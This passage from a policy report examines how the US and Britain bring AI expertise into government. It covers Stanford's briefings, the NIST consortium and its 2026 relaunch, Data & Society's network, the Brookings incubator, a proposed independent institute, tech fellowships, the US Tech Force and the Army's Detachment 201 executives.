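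Stanford's own record also complicates the explanation. In August 2024, 27 congressional staff spent three days on its campus, and thousands of federal employees took its online course that year. If Stanford's researchers saw the shock coming, they had unusually good opportunities to tell Washington, so either they did not mention it or the people they told did not pass it on or act on it. Stanford also published no edition of its review in 2024, because the team had postponed it until a new administration took office, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review website. All the DeepSeek releases described above fell within that gap.

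Officials may also have received warnings and ignored them. Riekhof and Lin write elsewhere in their paper that leaders can be surprised despite a warning because it came too early, they had more urgent problems, or it did not suit their agenda. They cite the numerous warnings of a pandemic before COVID-19, and the Tet Offensive of 1968, when American analysts detected the enemy's buildup in Vietnam but did not expect a major attack during the holiday. They also caution that blaming a failure of warning lets policymakers avoid responsibility for their own inaction. But in discussing DeepSeek, they do not examine who received a warning or what that person did with it, so this explanation remains possible.

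Investors had a great deal of money at stake and could pay for expert advice, but the market still fell sharply. Some of the selling may have been a reaction to the publicity or to other people's selling, but the fall still suggests that the problem was wider than poor contact between officials and academics. Riekhof and Lin offer a second cause that would explain both reactions. They argue that observers assumed better AI always required better hardware, and did not consider that Chinese engineers might adapt their software to weaker chips. Regular meetings with researchers would not necessarily correct that assumption, especially if the researchers shared it.

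The second cause seems more convincing, though the evidence is too thin to settle the matter. The cause affects what a government should do. If officials had not heard about DeepSeek, more meetings would have helped. If they were working from a false assumption, a red team told to build a strong model with restricted chips would have been more useful. If they had heard the warning and dismissed it, they would have needed a duty to respond, which a university cannot impose.

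### What Stanford can see, and who supports it

DeepSeek was also an unusually easy case for outside experts, because the company published its methods and let anyone download its models. Riekhof and Lin write that public sources provide ample early warning of new technologies, which may well be true of quantum computers or batteries but is much less true of AI models that companies keep for internal use. The Tech Futures Lab has not announced any arrangement for access to unreleased models.

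The review's foreword shows how far universities trail companies in computing power. In 2024, Princeton planned to buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips for about $9 million, while Meta planned to buy 350,000 for about $10 billion. The co-chairs conclude that independent analysis of AI's risks will become more important and harder to do. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Crosscutting Themes and Commonalities* (2026) adds that private companies talk of spending at least a hundred times as much on AI research as the federal government does.

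At the lab's retreat, Rice said that the government "doesn't really even have the capacity to test" the most powerful tools. That was too strong, since the United States has a testing center that has evaluated models including DeepSeek's. But Stanford's leaders do see the need for such work. *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026) introduces a podcast on which Zegart discussed, in October 2026, why frontier models require independent testing.

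Several people who explain AI to officials for Stanford also hold positions at companies with a stake in the subject. Hennessy is chairman of Alphabet, which owns Google. He advised the review, opened the lab's retreat with Rice, and spoke on the last evening of the 2026 boot camp. Li runs an AI company, World Labs. Rice is on the board of C3.ai, which sells AI software, and Zegart is on the board of Kratos, a defense contractor, according to their biographies on the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) website. In October 2026, Alphabet's chief scientist, Demis Hassabis, appeared with Rice at a retreat for Hoover's supporters, according to the Hoover Institution's *Inside Hoover's 2026 Fall Retreat* (2026).

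Stanford publishes these roles, and they don't prove that anyone slanted a chapter or a lecture. They also bring in people who know how the industry works. The danger is that officials may hear mostly from people who consider the industry's success a national goal, and may not notice which questions those people seldom ask. Rice, for instance, warned journalists at the project's launch against regulating too soon and against accepting limits that adversaries would not. Her position is reasonable but disputed, and officials should also hear the opposing case from someone equally well informed.

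The lab gets its funding from the Hewlett Foundation rather than a technology company, which gives it some distance from the industry. But the chair of the foundation's board, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is also a Stanford law professor and a senior fellow at HAI. This overlap makes the foundation a weaker outside check on the lab's work, though it does not make the grant improper.

There is little evidence that any of this changes decisions. Stanford reports how many people it has taught and which parts of government it has briefed, but this doesn't show that any bill or rule changed as a result. Rice's hope that better understanding will produce better policy is plausible, and researchers have tested similar ideas in controlled trials of contact between scientists and legislators. HAI could run its own trial in a year when the boot camp has more suitable applicants than places, by choosing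 among them at random and comparing the later work of those who attended with that of those who did not.

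## Standing exchanges and policy incubators: the NIST consortium, a public-sector network and Brookings

Stanford's boot camp for congressional staff lasts three days, and staff who have questions later must find someone to ask. A standing exchange is meant to solve this by keeping officials and outside experts in contact. The US government started one in 2023 with hundreds of companies, universities and nonprofits. The research institute Data & Society leads an informal one for public officials. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, holds private meetings that it calls an incubator for policy ideas.

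### The NIST consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical guidance, which companies mostly follow by choice. In November 2023, while setting up the US AI Safety Institute, it invited organizations to join a consortium to support the institute's work. NIST wanted the institute to be "highly interactive because the technology is emerging so quickly".

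Organizations had 75 days to apply, and NIST received more than 600 letters of interest, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. Over 200 organizations had joined by February 2024 and more than 290 by December. Members included Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, MeriTalk reported. METR also joined, and its head, Elizabeth Barnes, welcomed the consortium in a statement that NIST published.

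Most members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract Congress created in the 1980s to let federal laboratories work with private partners. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but no money, so members pay for their own work, which is much easier for a large company than for a small charity. NIST expected members to bring expertise, data, products or models, but did not promise to use what they brought.

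In 2024 the consortium worked on five areas: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and the safety and security of models. The groups proposed at a NIST workshop in November 2023 had included one on Society and Technology. Serena Oduro, a policy manager at Data & Society, asked NIST to have every group consider civil society's concerns, since bias and discrimination also affect testing and synthetic content. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) reports that NIST did not act on the request and that the Society and Technology group became a Safety & Security group. This is one participant's account, but it fits the list of areas that NIST later published.

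Members met in person for the first time in December 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes some of the work they presented. One project concerned a template that organizations could use to report voluntarily how they manage the risks of generative AI. Another examined how to evaluate whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. This involves measuring what the model can do, working out who might misuse it and how, and designing suitable tests. Members also discussed safeguards for models that companies offer as an online service. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, a consultant at the auditing firm BABL AI, came away hopeful and valued having "a persistent space for outside organizations", according to the firm's own press release, *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST’s AI Safety Institute* (Werner,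 2024). The release did not name anything that NIST had changed.

It is hard to tell what NIST used from the consortium's work. NIST's main guidance on generative AI, the Generative AI Profile, appeared in draft in April 2024, only two months after NIST announced the consortium's members. A separate public working group on generative AI had existed since June 2023, according to a NIST timeline (2024), so the consortium may have contributed little to the draft. With the reporting template, members were working out how to apply guidance NIST had already written.

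Companies also had good reason to keep their most sensitive information out of the consortium, because their competitors belonged to it. The AI Safety Institute obtained unreleased models through separate agreements with individual companies.

### New terms and a new name

In March 2025, two months after President Trump took office, NIST sent members a revised agreement. It no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of them, dropped work on labeling synthetic content, and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". Wired reported the changes in a story that EMEA Tribune reprinted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. In June the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Oduro wrote that it was hard to imagine the consortium's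 future work succeeding.

The public then heard almost nothing about the consortium until May 29, 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. The relaunched consortium focuses on measurement, innovation and adoption, and has six task groups. One writes "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards that NIST passes to private standards bodies. Others look for gaps in the science of evaluation, design templates for documenting models and data, and study the weaknesses of language models used in intelligence analysis.

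NIST expected consortium activities to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*. That was 20 months after the members' first meeting. At AISI's doubling times, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete would grow sixfold to nineteenfold over that period. Some groups may have kept working out of public view, but the group on chemical and biological security had evidently stopped, because NIST announced that it was restarting that group.

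NIST also tightened the rules on what members may say. Members may describe the consortium in public only with a paragraph that NIST has written, though they may repost NIST's own announcements. They must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance, and NIST does not limit this requirement to articles about the consortium. NIST has a legitimate worry that a company could use its membership to suggest that the government had approved its product, and the set paragraph denies any endorsement. A ban on claiming endorsement would have addressed that worry, but the broader rule also makes it difficult for a member to warn the public that NIST is neglecting a danger.

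When NIST founded the consortium, it promised that the work would be "open and transparent". Now only members can see the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes, according to the consortium's membership page. NIST updated that page in October 2026 to call AI "super intelligence", the administration's new name for it.

Other rules may slow the consortium down. Nobody can take part, even informally, until the contract between NIST and their organization names them. If a new model raises an unexpected question, NIST cannot simply invite the person who knows most about it to the next meeting.

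### A network for public officials

Data & Society, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of technology, leads the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative (PTLC), according to its *Past Members*. The network began with ten research centers, most of them at universities. It now has more than 500 people, including scholars and local, state and federal officials, according to *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative*. Its organizers match officials with experts, respond to policy questions as they arise and write longer analyses. They work with state attorneys general, governors' offices, agencies and legislators.

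The network focuses mainly on how governments buy, use and regulate technology. When the network started, Data & Society cited public benefits and software that controls workplaces as examples. Data & Society's descriptions of the participants do not mention AI companies. An official might therefore learn little about an unreleased frontier model but a lot about how an algorithm can wrongly deny people benefits, which is the more pressing problem for many state officials.

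Data & Society's descriptions of the network include no meeting schedule or confidentiality rule. The organization stresses "trust-based relationships", which should make it easier for officials to admit what they do not understand. But an official who wants advice on an unannounced investigation needs to know who may repeat the conversation. Many policy groups handle this with the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

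The clearest evidence of what officials gained is a testimonial from Erie Meyer, former chief technologist at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In more than ten years in government and technology regulation, Meyer had never had such access to leading researchers, and called the difference "night and day". The testimonial includes no example of a decision that changed, and Meyer is now on the network's steering committee.

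The founders hoped the relationships would outlast any official's term or any administration. Meyer stayed involved with the network after leaving the government job. The network thus keeps an experienced person, but the agency may lose the contacts when the official leaves.

### Do relationships matter more than clear summaries?

In *Troubling translation* (2025), published in Internet Policy Review, Oduro, Meyer and two other researchers compared the NIST consortium with the PTLC. They used the two case studies to question the common advice that researchers should "translate" their findings for policymakers, which implies that difficult language is the main obstacle. They concluded that bringing research into policy takes more than simplified communication. It depends on building relationships and navigating the unequal settings in which academics, officials and practitioners meet.

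Oduro's experience at the NIST workshop fits part of this conclusion. The request was easy to understand, so a clearer summary would not have helped. But Oduro was already talking to the right agency at the workshop, and that contact, without any power over the agenda, did not help either.

Case studies help explain how such an exchange works and where it fails, and two can be enough to disprove the idea that plain language always solves the problem. They cannot show that relationships generally work better than summaries. Testing that would require comparing officials who received only a summary with similar officials who also got to know the researcher. The consortium and the PTLC also differ in many other ways, including who runs them, whether AI companies belong and what members must sign. Any of these could explain why one worked better than the other.

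Three of the four authors worked at Data & Society, which leads the PTLC, and the fourth was Meyer, so they were not neutral. Participants can describe things that outsiders never see, which is valuable when NIST publishes so little, but they may also be too generous to a network that their own employer runs. It would be useful for an independent researcher to check their account by interviewing officials who tried the PTLC and gave up on it.

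If the paper is right about relationships, a system that depends on personal contact may favor AI companies, which can afford far more staff to get to know officials than a university department can. The paper ends by recommending existing government mechanisms for bringing researchers into policymaking, which many academics may not know about. These formal routes could help people who have no contacts, provided that officials have to consider the input they receive this way.

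### The Brookings incubator

Sanjay Patnaik, who directs the Center on Regulation and Markets at Brookings, launched the AI Policy Idea Incubator in 2023. Patnaik wanted to close the information gap between the companies developing AI and the people who regulate it, through what Brookings calls an "early and regular information exchange". Its first topics were AI's effects on productivity, competition, and work, including how taxes and the social safety net might have to change.

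The incubator has held three invitation-only meetings, about a year apart. The first, an online roundtable in June 2023, covered how to regulate frontier AI and how government could attract and keep people able to do it. A larger meeting in May 2024 covered competition, labor markets and national security. The third, in April 2025, covered recent advances, federal and state legislation, jobs and economic growth. Brookings lists none since then. Yearly meetings are too infrequent to keep officials informed about what the models can do, though they may be enough for tax policy.

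Brookings calls the incubator a "consultative forum", which is a more accurate term. A business incubator selects young companies and helps them with money, space and advice until they can manage alone. A policy incubator would select promising ideas, help their authors turn them into workable proposals and find an official willing to take them up. Brookings describes none of these steps, and it does not name any proposal that came out of the meetings or that a government adopted.

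Anyone can follow Erica Fuchs's idea for a university network from the House bill to the pilot grant. The Brookings meetings have no public result, but they may still have been useful, because a participant could have taken an idea back to an agency and used it without telling anyone. Private meetings also let company staff and officials speak more freely. But the public cannot find out which companies attended, what they asked for or whether anyone disagreed.

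### The case for an independent institute

Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, another Washington think tank, argues that governments need better concepts before more meetings. People talk past one another when they use "AI safety" to refer to different problems. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, points out that the phrase has at least four meanings: making systems pursue the intended goals, testing them for dangerous capabilities, making products reliable, and designing institutions to govern AI development.

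Wallsten's model is the RAND Corporation, which became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Over about fifteen years, its researchers helped develop the concepts governments applied to nuclear weapons, such as deterrence and second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack). Wallsten concedes that RAND also made serious mistakes, notably over Vietnam, and that similar ideas might have emerged without it.

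Wallsten thinks no existing body can do this work for AI. New government bodies are politically fragile, while old ones become hard to reform and depend on whoever controls their budgets and appointments. The NIST consortium is a good example of this fragility, since its terms, aims and name all changed within a year and a half of a new president taking office. But Wallsten goes too far in calling the US AI Safety Institute "dismantled" and saying that much the same happened to Britain's. A narrower mission is a real loss, but a much smaller one than closure. The US institute, now called CAISI, still evaluates models, and Britain's ran pioneering tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

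Universities can close a center even when it has money. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an influential research group on long-term risks, shut in April 2024, after the faculty that housed it froze its fundraising and declined to renew contracts. Wallsten blames a poor fit with the university's rules, though some accounts also cite controversies about the institute's director. The PTLC has reduced this risk by drawing on many universities. Meyer was at Georgetown when *Troubling translation* appeared and has since moved to Columbia, but still helps to steer the network. The network's weakness is that people with full-time jobs elsewhere are unlikely to spend ten years together on one research program.

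Wallsten argues that bodies that depend on industry money tend to make statements everyone can accept. Wallsten cites the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely fund, and calls it "a very well-funded conversation". Companies did not found the Brookings incubator, and a federal agency runs the NIST consortium, so neither is a direct test of the argument. Still, the incubator has produced conversation and no public proposal. Industry funding may make this problem worse, but people with opposing interests who meet once a year may have it whoever funds them.

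Wallsten proposes a freestanding institute with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year, roughly a third of OTA's last full budget in 2019 prices. AI companies would provide most or all of a $250 million endowment that they could not take back, and donors would get no board seats or veto. The institute would spend 4.8% of the initial endowment each year, which it could sustain forever if its investments earned 4.8% a year above inflation. At 4%, the money would run out after about 46 years, far longer than most research grants last.

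An endowment would protect the institute once it was funded. Before that, Wallsten wants two or three AI companies and one or two foundations to pay for a small start. The institute would show its early research to possible donors during the first two years, so the scholars would choose their first topics while the companies decided whether to give $250 million. A foundation could reduce that pressure by being the only funder in those years.

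The institute would not ask for access to companies' models, because it would study incentives and institutions rather than what a particular model can do. It would therefore avoid a problem METR has described, which is that a tester has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. Wallsten notes that RAND's strategists did not need enriched uranium. But they did have classified military information, and some of their best-known work on protecting bombers from a surprise attack relied on it. Wallsten also wants the institute to report every year on whether companies' safety policies constrain them. It could compare the published policies without special access, but it could not tell from them whether a company had broken its own rules with a model it used only internally.

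Wallsten and *Troubling translation* agree that simplified summaries are not enough, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Wallsten would put the institute far from Washington, to protect it from political pressure, and hire a senior editor so that policy advisers could read the research itself. If relationships matter as much as Oduro and colleagues believe, many of those advisers will never read it. Wallsten allows for this kind of failure by proposing that the founders redesign or close the institute if, after five years, people with no stake in its survival find that the research has not informed a single policy, regulatory or corporate decision.

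## Fellowships and secondments that place technologists in government

Wallsten's institute would depend on busy policy advisers reading its research. Fellowships and secondments avoid this by putting someone who already understands the research in the office where officials make decisions. In the United States, a charity can pay a technologist to work for a member of Congress, a university can lend one to a federal agency, or an agency can hire one for a fixed term. Since 2025 the Army has also commissioned technology executives as part-time officers.

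Technologists who join the government bring skill and recent experience, but they cannot bring their old company's records. Former staff of AI companies usually remain bound by confidentiality agreements, and their knowledge of unreleased models starts to go out of date when they leave. Fellowships and secondments therefore improve an office's competence more than its access to company information. They also let expert advice reach decisions more directly, since the expert may be drafting the text.

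### A year in Congress

TechCongress, a nonprofit founded by the former House staffer Travis Moore, has placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress since 2015. It uses donations to pay them for about a year, so the host office pays nothing. TechCongress says equal numbers join Democratic and Republican offices, where they write letters and memos, do research and staff hearings. One fellow, Victoria Houed, applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection but went to the office of the Speaker of the House, according to *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), a news column reposted by QOSHE.

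TechCongress chose 14 fellows for 2025. They began with an orientation on how Congress works and which offices handle which issues, then joined their host offices. Ilona Bodnar, for instance, went to the Senate's homeland security committee. TechCongress reported that the group supported legislation on the responsible use of generative AI, age verification and national cybersecurity. At the end of the year, Bodnar and four others took permanent jobs in Congress. One of them, Connor Sandagata, became a policy advisor to Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, on subjects including AI, export controls and permits for data centers. According to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), 35 former fellows, out of 130, have become full-time congressional staff.

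An advisor with Sandagata's portfolio can shape a bill. But congressional staff write in the name of the member they work for, so a finished bill or letter rarely shows what a fellow contributed. A list of the subjects fellows worked on does not show whether their help improved the legislation.

Researchers have measured the effect of visiting technologists more precisely in health insurance. After the pandemic, states resumed checking whether people still qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The US Digital Service, a White House unit that hired technologists for limited terms, worked with federal Medicaid officials to help four states do this. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent* summarizes a 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, which estimated that the help increased automated renewals by 21.6 percentage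 points compared with other states and cut procedural denials by 8.3 points. This is good evidence that technologists can improve a public service when they work alongside people who know the program. Advice on a frontier AI bill is much harder to evaluate because it has no comparable outcome to measure.

### Donors and the fellows they pay for

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, focuses on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. It funds fellows to work full-time for one or two years in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. Its *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists pay of $78,000 a year for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 towards benefits. Past hosts include the Commerce Department and the Senate Commerce Committee, both of which handle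 AI policy.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was funding Horizon's AI fellows. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grantmaker had long worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would draw legislators' attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to licensing rules that large companies could meet more easily than small ones.

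Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association chose the fellows, but these donors had a more obvious interest than Open Philanthropy, because Congress was debating whether to regulate them.

Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan and says that it does not direct its fellows' policy work. TechCongress has no policy positions and says that no funder provides more than 20% of its budget or influences which fellows it selects, how it trains them or where they work. These are sensible protections against a donor who wants a particular amendment, but they do less to limit donors' power to decide which subjects get extra experts. If donors pay for specialists in catastrophic risk but not in consumer fraud, Congress will learn more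 about catastrophic risk, even if every fellow is neutral.

Congressional ethics rules restrict work that benefits a fellow's sponsor. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, warned that Congress lacked systems to enforce its rules and that even the appearance of a conflict could damage public trust. Such conflicts are harder to identify when the sponsor is a charity motivated by a belief about AI than when it is the fellow's employer, because almost any AI bill could help or hinder the charity's aims.

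There is good evidence that donor-funded fellows reach influential offices, but little that they change what those offices do. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favorable assessment written for donors, reports that every fellow who had completed the program stayed in policy or public service. A supporter could take this as evidence that the program builds lasting expertise, and a critic that it builds a lasting network. Comparing offices with and without fellows would help measure their influence, though offices already worried about catastrophic AI risk may be more likely to ask for a Horizon fellow. Congress could avoid much of the dispute by paying for more technical staff itself.

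### Borrowing experts from universities

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows federal agencies to borrow staff from universities, state, local and tribal governments, federally funded research centers and some nonprofits. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency may extend it for up to two more. The two employers negotiate who pays, so the agency may cover all, some or none of the salary. A professor who studies how to test language models could spend two years at the Commerce Department without leaving the university's payroll, then return to teaching.

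Companies cannot lend staff under the act, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Federal law also makes it a crime for officials, including borrowed ones, to take part in a particular matter that affects their own financial interests or those of their employer. For a professor on loan, this covers the university that still employs them, but not automatically an AI company that has funded their laboratory. Other ethics rules may still require the professor to step aside in that case.

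The act is still in force, and agencies such as the National Science Foundation have long relied on visiting academics. GAO found in 2022 that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, lacked complete data on how agencies used these assignments, so it is impossible to tell how many AI researchers have served this way or what they worked on.

### The US Tech Force

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) created the US Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. Agencies pay the salaries, which OPM advertised at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. OPM assesses the applicants and puts the qualified ones on a shared list for agencies to choose from, so that each agency doesn't have to run its own search (Federal News Network, *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*,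 2025).

The plan was large by federal standards. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, compares it with the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge, which hired around 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps, an early-career fellowship with 70 people in its 2024 cohort. But the government had just lost a lot of technical experience. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) noted that the administration had pushed out hundreds of thousands of employees and dismantled many technology units before it started recruiting.

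By May 2026 OPM had hired about 200 people for Tech Force, but only ten had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said the program was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson said it would still reach the goal.

About 30 companies agreed to support the program, and some of their managers were to take leave to work for the government. These managers may own shares in their companies and expect to return to them. The criminal conflict-of-interest law applies to federal employees, but *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reported that it remained unclear how the managers would avoid conflicts. As of April, Kupor would not rule out the risk of conflicts, according to *The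 Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (FedScoop, 2026) reported that no manager from industry had started as of late May.

The Tech Force may do more to modernize government software than to explain frontier AI. A young engineer can improve an agency's systems without having trained a large model or seen how a leading AI company tests one. To get people with that experience, the government would have to recruit at a more senior level, where candidates tend to have larger financial interests in the industry.

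### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

On June 13, 2025, the Army swore in four executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. Two were chief technology officers: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells data and AI software, and Andrew Bosworth of Meta. Kevin Weil was OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, who had earlier led research there, was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. None had a military background, and the Army shortened their initial training to two weeks.

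The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) described the technology executives who became officers in the unit as senior advisors on targeted technology projects. An Army spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that they would advise on broad subjects, such as how to recruit and train people with technical skills. They must serve at least 112 hours a year, about 14 working days, and can work remotely, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*.

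Their companies were also doing business with the military. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that Palantir had a $759 million Army contract to develop AI, and that OpenAI announced a $200 million defense contract within days of the ceremony. Shortly before the ceremony, Meta announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril to seek military work. Sankar had sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock the previous year. He would earn roughly $10,000 a year as a reserve officer, which he promised to donate to a soldiers' charity.

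Military.com interviewed nearly two dozen Army and Pentagon officials, defense analysts and congressional aides. They strongly supported bringing technical talent into the military, but nearly all criticized how the Army had introduced the unit. Some officials warned that competitors would suspect favoritism whenever one of the four executives' companies won a contract. The Army replied that the executives would not make purchasing decisions and that it wanted competition among suppliers.

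On July 1 the Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. According to MeriTalk's summary of the letter, the group warned that the executives might use nonpublic government information to help their employers. The inspector general does not appear to have published a finding.

The Army later described much stricter rules. In June 2026, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the officers must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests, disclose their finances confidentially, take yearly ethics training and have lawyers review each task (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026). The spokesperson also said the law bars them from choosing vendors.

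That seems to contradict the 2025 report that the executives would not recuse themselves from business with the Defense Department. The Army may have tightened its rules, but both accounts could also be accurate, since an executive could avoid Army tasks that affect Palantir while still selling the company's software to the Army as a civilian.

Even strict recusal would leave some gaps. Federal conflict-of-interest law covers particular matters, such as a contract or a rule aimed at one industry, but generally not broad policy. An officer who persuaded generals to buy more commercial software might never work on a contract, yet the advice could benefit every company that sells such software. A recused executive would also still know which problems the Army most wants to solve.

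Strict rules also reduce the value of the advice. Army chief technology officer Alex Miller told DefenseScoop that Sankar could not work on any AI program in his reserve role, though he had been very helpful on managing talent. The restriction was justified, but it kept the Army from using the AI expertise of one of the best-known executives in military AI. His advice on talent may well be useful, but the Army could have gotten such advice from someone with a smaller conflict of interest.

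According to Miller, the first group also helped the Army place software developers with operational units, identify supply chains for critical munitions, and adapt self-driving car technology for robots in the air and at sea. The Army has published few details, so outsiders can't check what the executives changed or whether any advice favored their companies. A civilian advisory committee would generally have had to announce its meetings and make its records available. When asked why the executives could not advise as civilians, Miller said that they wanted to serve in uniform and that units respond differently to someone wearing one.

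The Army is expanding the program. *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (U.S. Army, 2026) announced three more officers: Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research group. The Navy also wants to commission technology experts directly into its Reserve, according to *Navy’s new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* (Harper, 2026).

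### Where former chief AI officers go

The usual fear of a revolving door is that officials will go easy on an industry because they hope to work in it later or expect to return to it. In October 2026, Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* examined the careers of 27 former federal chief AI officers, who oversaw their agencies' use of AI, and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers and seldom redirected them.

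This weakens the idea that the post is mainly a way into a new career in industry. It is less reassuring about people who came from industry, because returning there would also reinforce an existing career. Greg Barbaccia, the federal government's chief information officer, announced in July 2026 that he would return to Palantir (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*). His post was different from the ones Brookings studied, but his path shows how continuing an existing career can still raise the revolving-door question.

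Officials can also take their experience into the private sector while continuing to work on AI. Travis Hoppe spent 15 years in federal service and became the first chief AI officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Hoppe now has the same title at a company, GroundVue, according to GovCIO's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*.

The Revolving Door Project, which scrutinizes public officials' industry ties, has counted over 100 former senior Biden administration staff who went to AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. That gives the companies many potential contacts, particularly if the same people return to government under a future Democratic president. But the count does not measure what share of senior staff made such a move, and it covers many jobs besides chief AI officer. The Brookings sample is small, with each person making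 up almost 4% of it, and most chief AI officers manage how their own agency uses AI. Officials who write rules for AI companies or test their models could follow quite different career paths. Neither source shows whether the prospect of a job changed anyone's decisions in office.

### Slow hiring and short terms

The government has plenty of applicants. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, said in November 2026 that about 11,000 technologists had expressed interest in public service through the organization. At NobleReach, another nonprofit that places technologists, applications rose from 250 for 20 places in its first cohort to 3,000 in its third. Anastasoff suggested that agencies ask whether they could hire an interested person within two months. MeriTalk reported that many cannot, and that candidates take other jobs while they wait for paperwork and security checks.

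The Tech Force's shared list shortened the search for candidates, but agencies still had to complete the later hiring steps. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said that onboarding still took a long time. Pete Waterman, who directs the government's cloud security program, wrote that the legal preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. The government temporarily placed him on leave because of the post, according to FedScoop, which is likely to discourage other officials from describing such problems publicly.

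The Army cut the time needed to commission a technical expert from more than 18 months to about six, which shows that an agency can speed up its hiring. Given the pace of AI progress that AISI has measured, even six months is a long wait for advice on frontier AI.

Pay is also an obstacle, though Anastasoff argued that it is not the only one. Leading AI researchers can earn several times Horizon's senior salary, and a mortgage or an unvested stock grant can make even one year in government hard to afford. Britain's AISI pays its technical staff more than most civil servants earn, but few American agencies are free to do so. A program that lets people keep their company shares attracts more senior technologists, but it also creates the conflicts of interest that the Army is trying to manage.

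When a technologist's fixed term ends, the office loses someone who understands both the technology and the agency. Colleagues who dislike the technologist's project may only have to wait for that person to leave. Permanent jobs do not fully prevent the loss of expertise either. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* found that many recent AI hires were still on probation when the mass dismissals of 2025 began, so agencies could remove them easily. That year, a research group at the Internal Revenue Service lost 63 people who had worked on AI, even though the agency planned to use more AI.

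A House bill introduced in November 2026 would give federal technology fellows a faster path to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026). Some TechCongress fellows have already wanted to stay in government, and the bill could help agencies keep fellows after training them. But those who stay will need regular contact with AI developers to keep their knowledge current.

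## Britain's AI Security Institute: a research lab inside government

AISI is part of a British government department. Its technologists keep up with the newest models because their job is to study them, and they regularly test systems that companies have not yet released. They report what they find to the developers, ministers and security agencies, and publish some of it.

### From a taskforce to an institute

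In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at Downing Street. Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even them, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. The article traces the institute to this meeting, though the government had announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models a month earlier. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce in June.

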